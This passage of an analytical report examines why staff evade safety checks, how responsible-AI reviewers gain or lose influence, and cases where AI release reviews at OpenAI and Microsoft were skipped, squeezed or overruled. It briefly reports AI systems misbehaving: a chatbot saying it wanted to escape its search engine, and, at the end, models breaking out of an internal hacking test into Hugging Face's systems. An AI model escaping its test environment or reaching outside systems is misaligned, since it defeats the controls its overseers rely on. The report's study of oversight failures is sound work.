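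Delay matters more when a deadline is close. Kurowski, Fähnrich and Roßnagel (2018), in *On the possible impact of security technology design*, asked groups of people to solve complex, creative tasks for imaginary customers while using restrictive security technology. Everyone knew the security policies and the consequences of breaking them or delivering late. The groups broke the policies late in the experiment, when time pressure was highest. Participants' frustration correlated strongly (0.77) with how much the technology got in the way of their work.

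The deadline may not have been the only cause. Time pressure rose steadily throughout the session, so by the time participants broke the rules, they were also more tired and had had longer to find gaps in the rules. But they had accepted the same restrictions earlier, so the restrictions alone probably didn't provoke them.

The wider research on compliance also suggests that time and effort matter. In the meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues, the burden of complying had a correlation of −0.33 with compliance, three times as large as the correlation for severe punishment. That burden includes more than waiting, and most of the underlying studies measured intentions rather than behavior. Still, the result fits the interviews at the multinational, where many employees described making their own arrangements because IT support was slow.

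A three-week wait for a safety review is harder to ignore than a ten-second pause, but it also gives people more legitimate ways to respond. A product manager can complain, work on something else or ask a senior executive to hurry the reviewers. Delays probably push teams towards evasion most when they come late in a project, when the launch date is already public and no other work remains.

### A no with nothing in its place

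After a refusal, the employee still has to send the file, analyse the data or finish the feature. When a company bans public AI chatbots, for instance, its staff still have reports to summarise and can use a chatbot on their phones. An approved chatbot that works about as well would remove most of the reason to break the ban.

The best workplace evidence for this comes from the Dutch professional services company, where interviewees most often blamed the lack of a suitable approved tool. These were their own accounts, and some may have blamed a missing tool rather than admit they hadn't looked for one.

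In Nudge Security's *Debunking the “stupid user” myth in security*, nearly 70% of the participants who imagined a company blocking their access to an application said they would look for a workaround, and 32% said they would comply. Among those who instead imagined a nudge, a prompt that steers people towards safer behaviour without stopping them, 78% said they would probably respond to it.

Nudge Security sells such prompts, and its comparison favours them because complying with a block means giving up the application, while responding to a nudge might only mean answering a question about it. An employee could respond to every nudge and keep using risky software. The figures also describe imagined behaviour. They suggest that people expect to look for a workaround when they lose a tool they need, but they don't show that a nudge would make the company safer.

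*Less Is Not Always More*, a four-week field experiment, assigned 217 people in the United States to different versions of an application that blocked social media. A complete block reduced the time people spent working, while a partial block increased it. Introducing the restrictions gradually also worked better than imposing them at once. Jason Chan, who worked on the research, told the Carlson School that a full block is likely to backfire even when employees can't bypass or delete it, because the loss of social media distracts them (*Do social media blockers actually boost productivity*).

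A total ban can therefore fail even when people don't evade it. But the experiment measured working time, and its participants may have missed the breaks that social media gave them more than any particular site. It supports the idea that people cope better when a restriction still allows them something, though it can't show that offering an approved alternative would keep people from using a banned work tool.

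Reviewers at an AI developer can often offer such an alternative. If they refuse to let a team test its model on real customer records, they might supply artificial records with the same structure. If they hold back a public launch, they might allow a trial with a few vetted users. But when the danger comes from the ability the team wants to sell, reviewers may have to uphold a refusal without offering a substitute. For example, a biology model that could help design a pathogen can't be replaced by a harmless one that does everything else equally well unless somebody first works out how to separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones.

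### A no that people think is mistaken

If most of a check's past objections were groundless, people will expect the next one to be groundless too, and they will usually be right. Even a fairly accurate check can raise mostly groundless objections, because dangerous cases are rare.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its products in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. An automated check flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 10% of the 990 harmless changes, producing 99 false alarms. Of its 108 flags, only 9, or one in twelve, are for dangerous changes.

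Each engineer sees only some of these flags. If she has received ten, the chance that all were false is about 42% (11/12 to the tenth power). Many of her colleagues will have spent hours answering objections without seeing the check find a dangerous change. If they all start to dismiss its flags, the check will catch none of the dangerous changes, although it could have caught nine out of ten.

Making the check more sensitive would hardly change her experience. If it caught the tenth dangerous change as well, the share of real flags would rise from 8% to 9%. If it instead flagged only 1% of harmless changes, it would raise about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones, so nearly half its flags would be worth her attention. But a check that flags fewer changes may also miss some real dangers, so the team has to weigh those misses against the dangers that people ignore when false alarms are frequent.

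Egelman and colleagues describe the same problem with browser warnings about security certificates that can't be verified. False alarms far outnumber real attacks, and users get into the habit of ignoring warnings that rarely have consequences. They suggest this may explain why the words "security scan" didn't make people more patient in their experiment. The experiment didn't test that explanation, because it didn't vary how often the scan was wrong.

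Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about drug interactions and allergies that may not matter for a particular patient. The share of warnings they override can be a misleading measure of alarm fatigue. In the example above, an engineer with perfect judgement would dismiss 99 of the 108 flags, an override rate of 92%. A better measure is how many of the nine real flags an engineer dismisses, but someone has to review the dismissed flags to find out.

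The barcode systems in American hospitals often gave alerts only because a label wouldn't scan, yet staff still heeded many of the warnings about a wrong drug or patient. Perhaps this was because a nurse can check such a warning by looking at the drug in her hand.

An engineer often has no such way to find out. If reviewers hold back a model because it might help a criminal, and the company then fixes it, she sees no harm, which is also what she would see if the danger had never existed. She can easily count the refusal as a false alarm, and reviewers who prevented a disaster may get no credit for it. But when the same team approves something harmless, everyone can see that the approval was right.

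Explanations can help here, because they let people judge a refusal by its reasons when they can't judge it by its results. Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories*, surveyed 553 professionals about why employees might retaliate against stricter security policies by misusing company computers. People who thought they had been given an adequate explanation felt less restricted by the policies. People who trusted their organisation more retaliated less, and trust accounted for part of the link between feeling restricted and retaliating. The survey can't show whether the explanation produced the trust or people who already trusted their employer were easier to satisfy. The security-scan experiment is better evidence on that point because it assigned the explanation at random, though its delays were very short.

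### Weighing the four causes

Of the four explanations, delay has the strongest support. It is the only one for which a randomised experiment isolated the cause and recorded people cutting corners, and other evidence on time and effort supports it too. The lack of an alternative ranks second. It is plausible and employees often mention it, but the evidence is mainly interviews and stated intentions. The arithmetic of false alarms is sound, and anyone checking for rare dangers has to account for it, but no one knows how quickly engineers would stop listening to a human reviewer.

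Refusal by itself has the weakest support as a cause of evasion. Reactance is real, but its measured effects are small, and the average worker accepted a ban when Flaugh tested one directly. His result concerned social media, though, and no experiment here refused people something they needed for their work while holding constant the speed of the answer, the alternatives and the quality of the reasons.

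These causes can also make one another worse. A check that raises many false alarms gives reviewers more cases, so answers take longer. If the answer is no, the delay leaves the engineer less time to find an alternative before the launch. She may well describe her problem as a refusal, because the refusal happened last.

A developer could use its own records to partly separate the effects of refusals and delays. It could compare how often teams went ahead without permission after a quick refusal with how often they did so while waiting on a request that reviewers later approved. If many teams went ahead before an approval, refusals can't have been the reason in those cases. The records would miss teams that never asked, so the developer would have to look for unreviewed launches separately.

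## How safety and ethics reviewers gain and lose influence in technology companies

A safety team could lose influence by refusing a launch, even if nobody evades the refusal. Suppose reviewers hold up a product manager's launch. She obeys, but doesn't invite them to the early meetings for her next product. She has broken no rule, but the reviewers hear about the new product later and have less chance to change it. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the team can still refuse a launch but has little say in anything before that.

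Most of the evidence on whether engineers route around safety teams they see as blockers comes from responsible-AI staff at technology companies, who review products for unfairness, privacy problems and other harms to users. Few of them test frontier models for dangerous abilities, so the findings apply imperfectly to teams that do. But many of them have never had the power to block anything, so if they also lack influence, a reputation for blocking can't be the only reason safety teams lack it.

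### Policies that change little

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what its staff do. The idea dates from the 1970s, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to AI. A company under pressure from outsiders may publish principles and set up committees partly to look legitimate, while the people who build its products carry on much as before. Schools are an older example, since a principal can announce a reform but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone teaches differently.

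In policy–practice decoupling, staff ignore the policy. For example, a company requires a safety review, but teams launch without one. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, every team completes the review, but no review changes a launch. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to means–ends decoupling because its results are hard to measure.

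### Agreeable colleagues, unchanged launches

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may leave out the most constrained staff.

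The interviewees described the engineers and product managers they worked with as mostly "agreeable". One woman, whom the paper calls Sam, remembered teams at her former company saying they had no time and had to launch, but she remembered no antagonism. But some colleagues became defensive, and others acknowledged a criticism and then said they wouldn't act on it.

Even friendly teams often did not carry out recommendations. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted advice that would delay a launch date set by senior leaders. Company metrics rewarded growth, so ethics staff had to justify anything that might slow it. An intern called James had to find evidence that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations like this particularly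 harmed ethics staff, who relied on personal relationships and had to rebuild them each time.

Ethics staff faced these obstacles even when they had refused nothing, and most couldn't refuse because they had no authority to require changes before a launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the team when it got in the way of somebody's product.

Some interviewees thought that objecting could hurt them. Sam called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, but he left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to report it with no protection. Others changed how they presented their work. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. The interviews don't show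 whether her recommendations fared better than anyone else's.

Gabriel, another ethics worker, thought much of the annoyance came from teams hearing major suggestions late in a project, and that involving ethics workers early would remove most of the anger. This is consistent with the evidence that people cut corners when a check slows them down near a deadline.

Depending on goodwill also affected which projects the ethics staff saw. They worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or frustrated. This is a poor way to choose what to review, since careless teams probably need it more. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and that such problems "rarely surface" there.

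Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers can't resent a team for blocking them if they don't know it exists.

### More rules, similar priorities

A few interviewees already worked at companies with firmer rules, which required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive products. Most of those who described such a process liked it, though it also gave them more power.

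Arrangements like these have since become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, responsible-AI work usually depended on a few motivated individuals. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. Some employees' own targets now include documenting their models' performance. In one of the few studies to return to the same people, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

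The gap between policy and practice therefore seems to have narrowed. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, report that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short-staffed and have to fit their evaluations into the product schedule. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. Some practitioners fear that they are only ticking boxes, which would be an example of means–ends decoupling.

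That count of 120 is weaker evidence than it looks. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People who do responsible-AI work have good reason to notice when others ignore them, while a product manager might say the advice was vague or wrong. Repeated interviews with similar people can show that a complaint is widespread, but not whether the cause is the reviewers' lack of power, their manner or the quality of their advice.

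Deng and colleagues also collected the arguments that practitioners use to win their leaders' support: reducing the effort that responsible-AI work takes, protecting long-term profit and reputation, meeting customers' demands, and complying with current or future regulation. Regulation was particularly persuasive at companies that already had a strong legal or compliance department. Reducing effort is close to what a reviewer acting as an enabler would do, but the other arguments rely on pressure from outside the review team. Practitioners reported that these arguments were useful, but nobody measured how much influence each one gained.

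### The people reviewers try to persuade

Ethics staff in the earlier research treated product managers as the decision-makers. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked product managers about their own role, interviewing 25 of them and surveying 303 people in product-related jobs. They use "gatekeeper" to mean someone with the power to decide whether a product goes ahead, regardless of how helpful that person is.

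The product managers mostly described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior managers have set, rather than as gatekeepers. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with ethics. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. A reviewer could therefore spend months persuading a product manager who doesn't think the decision is hers.

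Incentives also discouraged caution. Jae, one of the interviewees, said that promotions depended on shipping products, and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward was a disaster. He objected partly to the refusal and partly to the lack of an alternative. A helpful reviewer might be able to offer an alternative, but can't change the company's promotion criteria.

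Survey respondents reported which responsible-AI practices they had adopted and which conditions existed at their workplace. Smith and colleagues estimated how strongly each condition was associated with each practice, adjusting for company size and industry. The table gives the range of the resulting odds ratios.

| Condition at the workplace | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
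| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible-AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking responsible-AI training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing AI tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues report odds ratios of up to fourteen for some practices under the right conditions. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance has odds of one to three. An odds ratio of fourteen therefore doesn't mean that a practice is fourteen times more likely, although Smith and colleagues describe some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely".

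Suppose that 25% of people at companies without responsible-AI principles take the training. An odds ratio of 7.06 would then mean that about 70% of people at companies with principles take it, which is 2.8 times as many. They couldn't be seven times as likely to take it, since that would mean a chance of more than 100%. The odds ratio is closer to the ratio of probabilities when a practice is rare. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that 43% of people with a policy did it, or nearly nine times as many.

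That would still be a large difference, but its exact size is uncertain because only 43 respondents (14.2%) had done adversarial testing. The policy also may not have caused the testing. A company that worries about its AI systems may write a policy and hire testers at about the same time, and Smith and colleagues suggest something similar. People who do the testing may also be more aware that a policy exists.

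The sample does not closely resemble the staff of a frontier AI developer. Fewer than half of the respondents were product managers, nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, and many were in manufacturing or retail. People qualified for the survey if they used generative AI in their everyday work, even if they built nothing with it. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees.

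In the survey, clear incentives were associated with practices that need money or several people, such as audits and adversarial testing. The link wasn't statistically significant for protecting data privacy or making systems more transparent, which one person can do more or less alone. This suggests that more demanding safety work depends on support from leadership. But the survey had no questions about how reviewers behaved, so it can't show whether leadership matters more than a reviewer's manner.

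### Helpful coaches and unwelcome testers

The governance team at one technology organisation came close to the ideal of a helpful reviewer but still had little effect. It wrote templates and training materials, coached people through them, answered questions and followed up on progress. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours there in 2023, observing meetings and working sessions, and interviewed both the governance team and data scientists.

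The data scientists largely ignored all this. One skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team completed them afterwards to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. Asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately told the researchers that it had none.

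This is strong evidence that being helpful isn't enough, although it comes from a single organisation and the researchers saw little of the work outside meetings. A mandate might not have solved the problem either, because the data scientists did the minimum when managers directly asked them to complete a task. An order can get a form completed, but a reviewer looking for hidden dangers also needs the team to think about the questions.

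Nahar and colleagues suspected that people saw the templates as irrelevant to their own work, so they tested a remedy on 29 practitioners. They used a language model to write stories about harm that each participant's own system might cause, and designed the stories to be specific, severe and surprising. In their opening example, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. Participants who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and they found five times as many new categories of harm. The researchers didn't follow participants back to work, so the experiment doesn't show whether their products became safer. But it suggests that some colleagues ignore reviewers because they can't see the danger, regardless of their opinion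 of the reviewers.

Testers who find a danger can quickly become unpopular. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. Eleven interviewees said red teaming happened after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean rebuilding the product.

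A red team testing a weather-prediction system began by producing fabricated disaster reports. Managers enjoyed these and thought they might work as social media promotion. Then the testers found a way to pause the sensors that fed the system, and the defenders couldn't fix the flaw. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. In another case, a boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the blue team should win to avoid trouble later.

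The testers were in a weak position to argue. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. External rules were of limited help. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

These accounts give only one side, and several of the interviewees were university researchers or had less than a year's experience. Still, the weather case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of raising an objection from the effect of lacking authority. The managers turned against the testers because they had found an expensive flaw, which a more tactful report would also have described. The managers were able to stop them because the testers had no authority to continue.

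### Goodwill or authority

One reading of this evidence is that reviewers depend on their colleagues' willing cooperation and use some of it up with each refusal, so people stop listening to a team that refuses too often. The other is that reviewers lack influence because nobody has to follow their recommendations, and being helpful doesn't change that.

The clearest support for the goodwill reading comes from research on ordinary employees. *Topic: Upward Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarises three studies that Burris published in 2012. At 281 restaurants, managers more often rated employees who challenged existing practices as poor performers, and gave better ratings to those who supported existing practices. In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals played managers and read an employee's comments. They judged an employee who challenged current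 practice to be less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less likely to accept the employee's ideas. A third study, of 51 student teams, found a similar pattern.

These studies compare people who challenge current practice with people who defend it. A friendly safety reviewer who joins a project early and proposes changes is also challenging current practice. Burris's results therefore suggest that people are penalized for objecting, but they don't show that a reviewer can avoid the penalty by acting as an enabler. Colleagues may also be less likely to hold objections against someone whose job is to raise them.

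A lack of authority better explains why responsible-AI staff lose arguments with people who like them. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had mostly agreeable colleagues, and Nahar's governance team was generous with its help, but neither group could make anyone act. Auditors report a similar problem. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% said they had made recommendations that went unimplemented, although a single ignored recommendation would be enough to count. Frontier developers sometimes make this limit on authority explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules as giving final release decisions to the chief executive or a designee, "informed by" the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group.

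Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, comes closest to separating the effect of goodwill from that of formal authority, because she compared two safety teams with the same formal powers. At a large American research university, health physicists oversaw radioactive materials in laboratories, and biosafety officers oversaw biological materials. Laboratories needed an internal licence for either kind. She studied 71 laboratories that dealt with both teams, using two years of observation and interviews.

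The biosafety officers concentrated on expert advice. They read up on each laboratory's science, visited about once a year for inspections and training, and left waste collection and other routine chores to contractors and the laboratories. The health physicists gave the same kind of advice but also collected radioactive waste, delivered supplies and calibrated equipment, chores that brought them into each laboratory two or three times a month.

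Researchers grumbled among themselves about both teams. But when a reorganisation gave them managers to complain to, they complained repeatedly about the biosafety officers and not about the health physicists. The biosafety officers eventually lost control over how they worked, and had to write down their expertise so that managers and other non-specialists could oversee compliance. The health physicists kept their independence, and Huising concludes that doing menial work gave them the knowledge and relationships they needed to win voluntary compliance.

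Goodwill mattered here, even to teams with formal authority, because managers could take some of that authority away. But the health physicists' frequent visits were also inspections, in which they tested floors and sinks for contamination and checked that nobody was eating in the laboratory. They did more helping and more policing than the biosafety officers, so the comparison can't show that refusing less often would have protected the biosafety officers. It also covers only two teams, and other differences between them could also matter. Radiation is easy to detect with a Geiger counter, which may have made the health physicists' warnings easier to believe, although Huising doesn't think the materials explain the teams' different outcomes.

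A lack of authority seems the better explanation for the weak position of most responsible-AI staff. Goodwill probably matters more once a team has some authority to protect. None of these studies shows a team that had real power to refuse and lost influence because it refused too often.

### What would tell them apart

A developer couldn't tell whether refusals weaken reviewers just by checking whether its strictest reviewers have the least influence. Reviewers who expect executives to overrule them may stop objecting, so a weak team could refuse less often than a powerful one, making refusals appear to increase influence. Risky projects also complicate the comparison, because reviewers refuse them more often and their managers may have other reasons to avoid review.

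Chance differences in who reviews a project could help test whether refusals use up goodwill. If a developer assigns requests by rota and some reviewers are stricter than others, similar projects will get different answers depending on whose turn it is. If refusals do use up goodwill, teams that happened to get a strict reviewer should bring their next project to review later than other teams do. If there is no difference, the goodwill explanation is much weaker.

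To test whether authority explains the reviewers' influence, the developer could require their approval in some product areas before others, while keeping the same reviewers. If recommendations in the first areas became more likely to take effect, authority would be the likely reason. If nothing changed, the rule might not have given the reviewers any real power.

Both tests need a measure of influence. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to stop a system from the right to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. They propose that developers publish how many decisions were challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many were stopped. They consider the second number the most informative, because a good challenge can improve a plan before anyone has to stop it. They also want a record, written before the decision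 takes effect, of whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge.

This proposal has no data behind it yet, and reviewers could inflate the count by challenging trivial things. The count would also omit every decision they never heard about, so a developer would also need to record how early reviewers joined each project. These records would then show a team with plenty of goodwill and no authority being invited early but changing few decisions. A team with authority and little goodwill would hear about projects late, but its objections would still change some of them.

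## How AI developers' release checks have been skipped, squeezed or overruled

Until developers publish records like these, outsiders have to judge release checks from individual cases revealed by press investigations, a lawsuit and one company's account of its own security failure. Most of the cases below involve OpenAI, and several depend on testimony given in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk runs a rival AI developer and wanted to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to look for skipped safety reviews there. The number of cases is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors.

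| Case | Who acted | What happened to the check | Earlier objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Microsoft | Users got the model before the safety board had approved it | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test |
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's management | The company's board found out afterwards | None known |
| New GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Altman, by one account | He told the board that three had approval when only one did | Unclear |
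| Launch of Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Microsoft | The launch went ahead despite a warning | OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly |
| A new GPT model, apparently 2023 | Altman, according to a colleague | He said it needed no safety review, but it got one | None known |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI | A government tester could not verify the final safeguards | None known |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Several teams at OpenAI | Staff noticed warning signs, but the testing continued | None known |

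### A test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies established its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India a chatbot based on an early version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval. Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

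The year is fairly certain. Fortune (2023) found a complaint about the chatbot, dated 23 November 2022, from a user in India. That was about three months before it became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

Microsoft at first denied that the test in India had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. According to Semafor, the company said in 2023 that it had been testing there since late 2020 with earlier models. If both the confirmation and the 2023 statement are right, the step that needed a review was putting a much more capable model into a test that had already been running for two years. That would have looked less like a launch than opening a new product does, so somebody may have judged the change too small to need review, though this is only a guess at how things seemed inside Microsoft.

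Little happened to anyone as a result of the breach in India. OpenAI's board learned of it from an employee, according to a New Yorker account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. The employee took Tasha McCauley, a board member, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, remembered the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

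The direct harm also seems to have been small. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the model did not pose a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company.

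On the other hand, thezvi argues that the test had permanent effects, because it helped put the chatbot's erratic character, known as Sydney, into the text that developers use to train later models. It is hard to attribute this to the test in India, because the public launch three months later produced far more writing about Sydney than a quiet test could have.

This case comes closest to the fear that people go around reviewers who tell them no, but the match is imperfect. OpenAI's advice was not a ruling by the joint panel, and the people who ignored it worked for another company with its own product to launch. None of the accounts identifies who at Microsoft made the decision, so it could have been a vice-president or a product team.

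### A warning that Microsoft overrode

Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023, despite OpenAI again having doubts. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 too early. OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Within days the strange answers were on the front page of the New York Times, and Microsoft limited what the chatbot could do.

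Nobody hid anything. OpenAI knew about the launch and correctly predicted the problem. Its warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they decided that launching was worth the risk. The check had reach and detection but lacked stopping power, because a company that receives a warning from a partner still decides whether to launch.

The case doesn't clearly show that the warning should have been a refusal, because the harm was mostly embarrassment and Microsoft could repair much of it in a few days by shortening conversations. An executive might reasonably conclude from this case that launching early and fixing the faults afterwards works well enough. Applying that lesson to a model that could help somebody attack a power grid would be dangerous, because the first fault might cause irreversible damage.

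### Approvals that reviewers had not given

In three other accounts, someone at the top of OpenAI claims that a check has been satisfied when it has not. None of the five ways around a check quite covers this, because the claim changes what everyone else believes the reviewers have decided, and can do so without changing what the reviewers see or when they see it.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. A false report like this removes the board's reason to ask more questions, though it does not by itself release an unreviewed feature to users.

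The second account comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, who testified under oath. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and his account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the board.

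Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put this as an assumption to an expert witness, who replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Molo and Murati were talking about the same model, they can't both be right, because she said the review took place. Her account is better evidence because she had first-hand knowledge and doesn't seem to have been trying to destroy Altman, since she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023.

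Murati's account is the only one of these in which an attempt to skip a review failed, and it failed because she could call the company's top lawyer and take his answer seriously. A junior engineer who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared a model would have had little reason to doubt it and no easy way to check. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the safety board caught the problem, and it could hardly have done so, since it can't review a model that nobody sends it.

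The third account concerns a proposed chip company rather than a model. After the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for it in February 2024, he insisted at an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who co-led a safety research team, sent a message urging him not to imply falsely that they had approved the effort. This account is milder, because "looped in" can be true even if the safety team only received an email. Someone in a hurry can use the phrase to suggest approval, and reviewers who join a project early and informally are more exposed to this than those who issue written decisions.

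OpenAI's board also struggled to find out what was going on. Toner said in 2024 that its members learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Another former member, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A board that doesn't know about a launch can't ask beforehand whether anyone reviewed it, though leaving a board uninformed isn't the same as skipping a safety review. Few people in November 2022 expected ChatGPT to matter as much as it did.

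None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But their interests differ, and their accounts agree that the board could not rely on what it heard about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the board was also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied the dishonesty. If she was right, the damage from one false claim of approval may have been greater than the risk from the model concerned, because staff would have learned that they could take the review less seriously.

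The board eventually removed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, and the India test was reportedly one of the red flags behind that decision. Staff and Microsoft objected, Altman returned within days, and McCauley and Toner, who had responded most firmly, lost their seats. Discovering the bypass therefore didn't strengthen the check at first. But the board's safety committee has since formally requested two delays to model releases, according to testimony by its chair quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026).

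### Tests that could not be finished

A developer can also launch a model before reviewers have properly tested the final version, even if nobody misleads them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. OpenAI then had to address a weakness in the model's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It said that it had done so, and that its own campaign of attacks by outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified, high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that the institute could not properly test that final version.

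Transformer concludes that "we do not know if GPT-5.5 is actually safe to release". This is fair as a statement about independent evidence, though OpenAI's own tests count for something. The case doesn't show that OpenAI hurried the institute on purpose. Even if everyone behaves well, when testers find a flaw, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, so the released version differs from the one they tested and needs testing again. More useful testing therefore makes a second round more likely, and the launch date may not leave time for it.

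The institute had no power to delay the release while it tried again, so OpenAI did not have to evade anything. A reviewer with that power would have had to either approve a repair on the developer's word or delay a launch over a flaw that was probably already fixed.

Companies can also squeeze a safety team by limiting its resources. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to its new "superalignment" team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that the team actually got between 1% and 2%, much of it on the oldest machines. Researchers thought OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing and said the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved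 the team the following year, and Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

That team did research and did not approve releases, so no check was skipped. The case is still relevant to whether safety teams are seen as blockers, because the team had blocked nothing and still lost out on a scarce resource to people whose work brought in revenue. Murati insisted on a review in one of these stories and told a safety lead to drop his complaint in another, which is a reason not to divide a company's managers into supporters and opponents of safety.

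### Warnings that nobody put together

In the most serious incident in the table, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The incident involved no launch and no bypass. Several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before it happened. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives enough dates to follow what each group knew.

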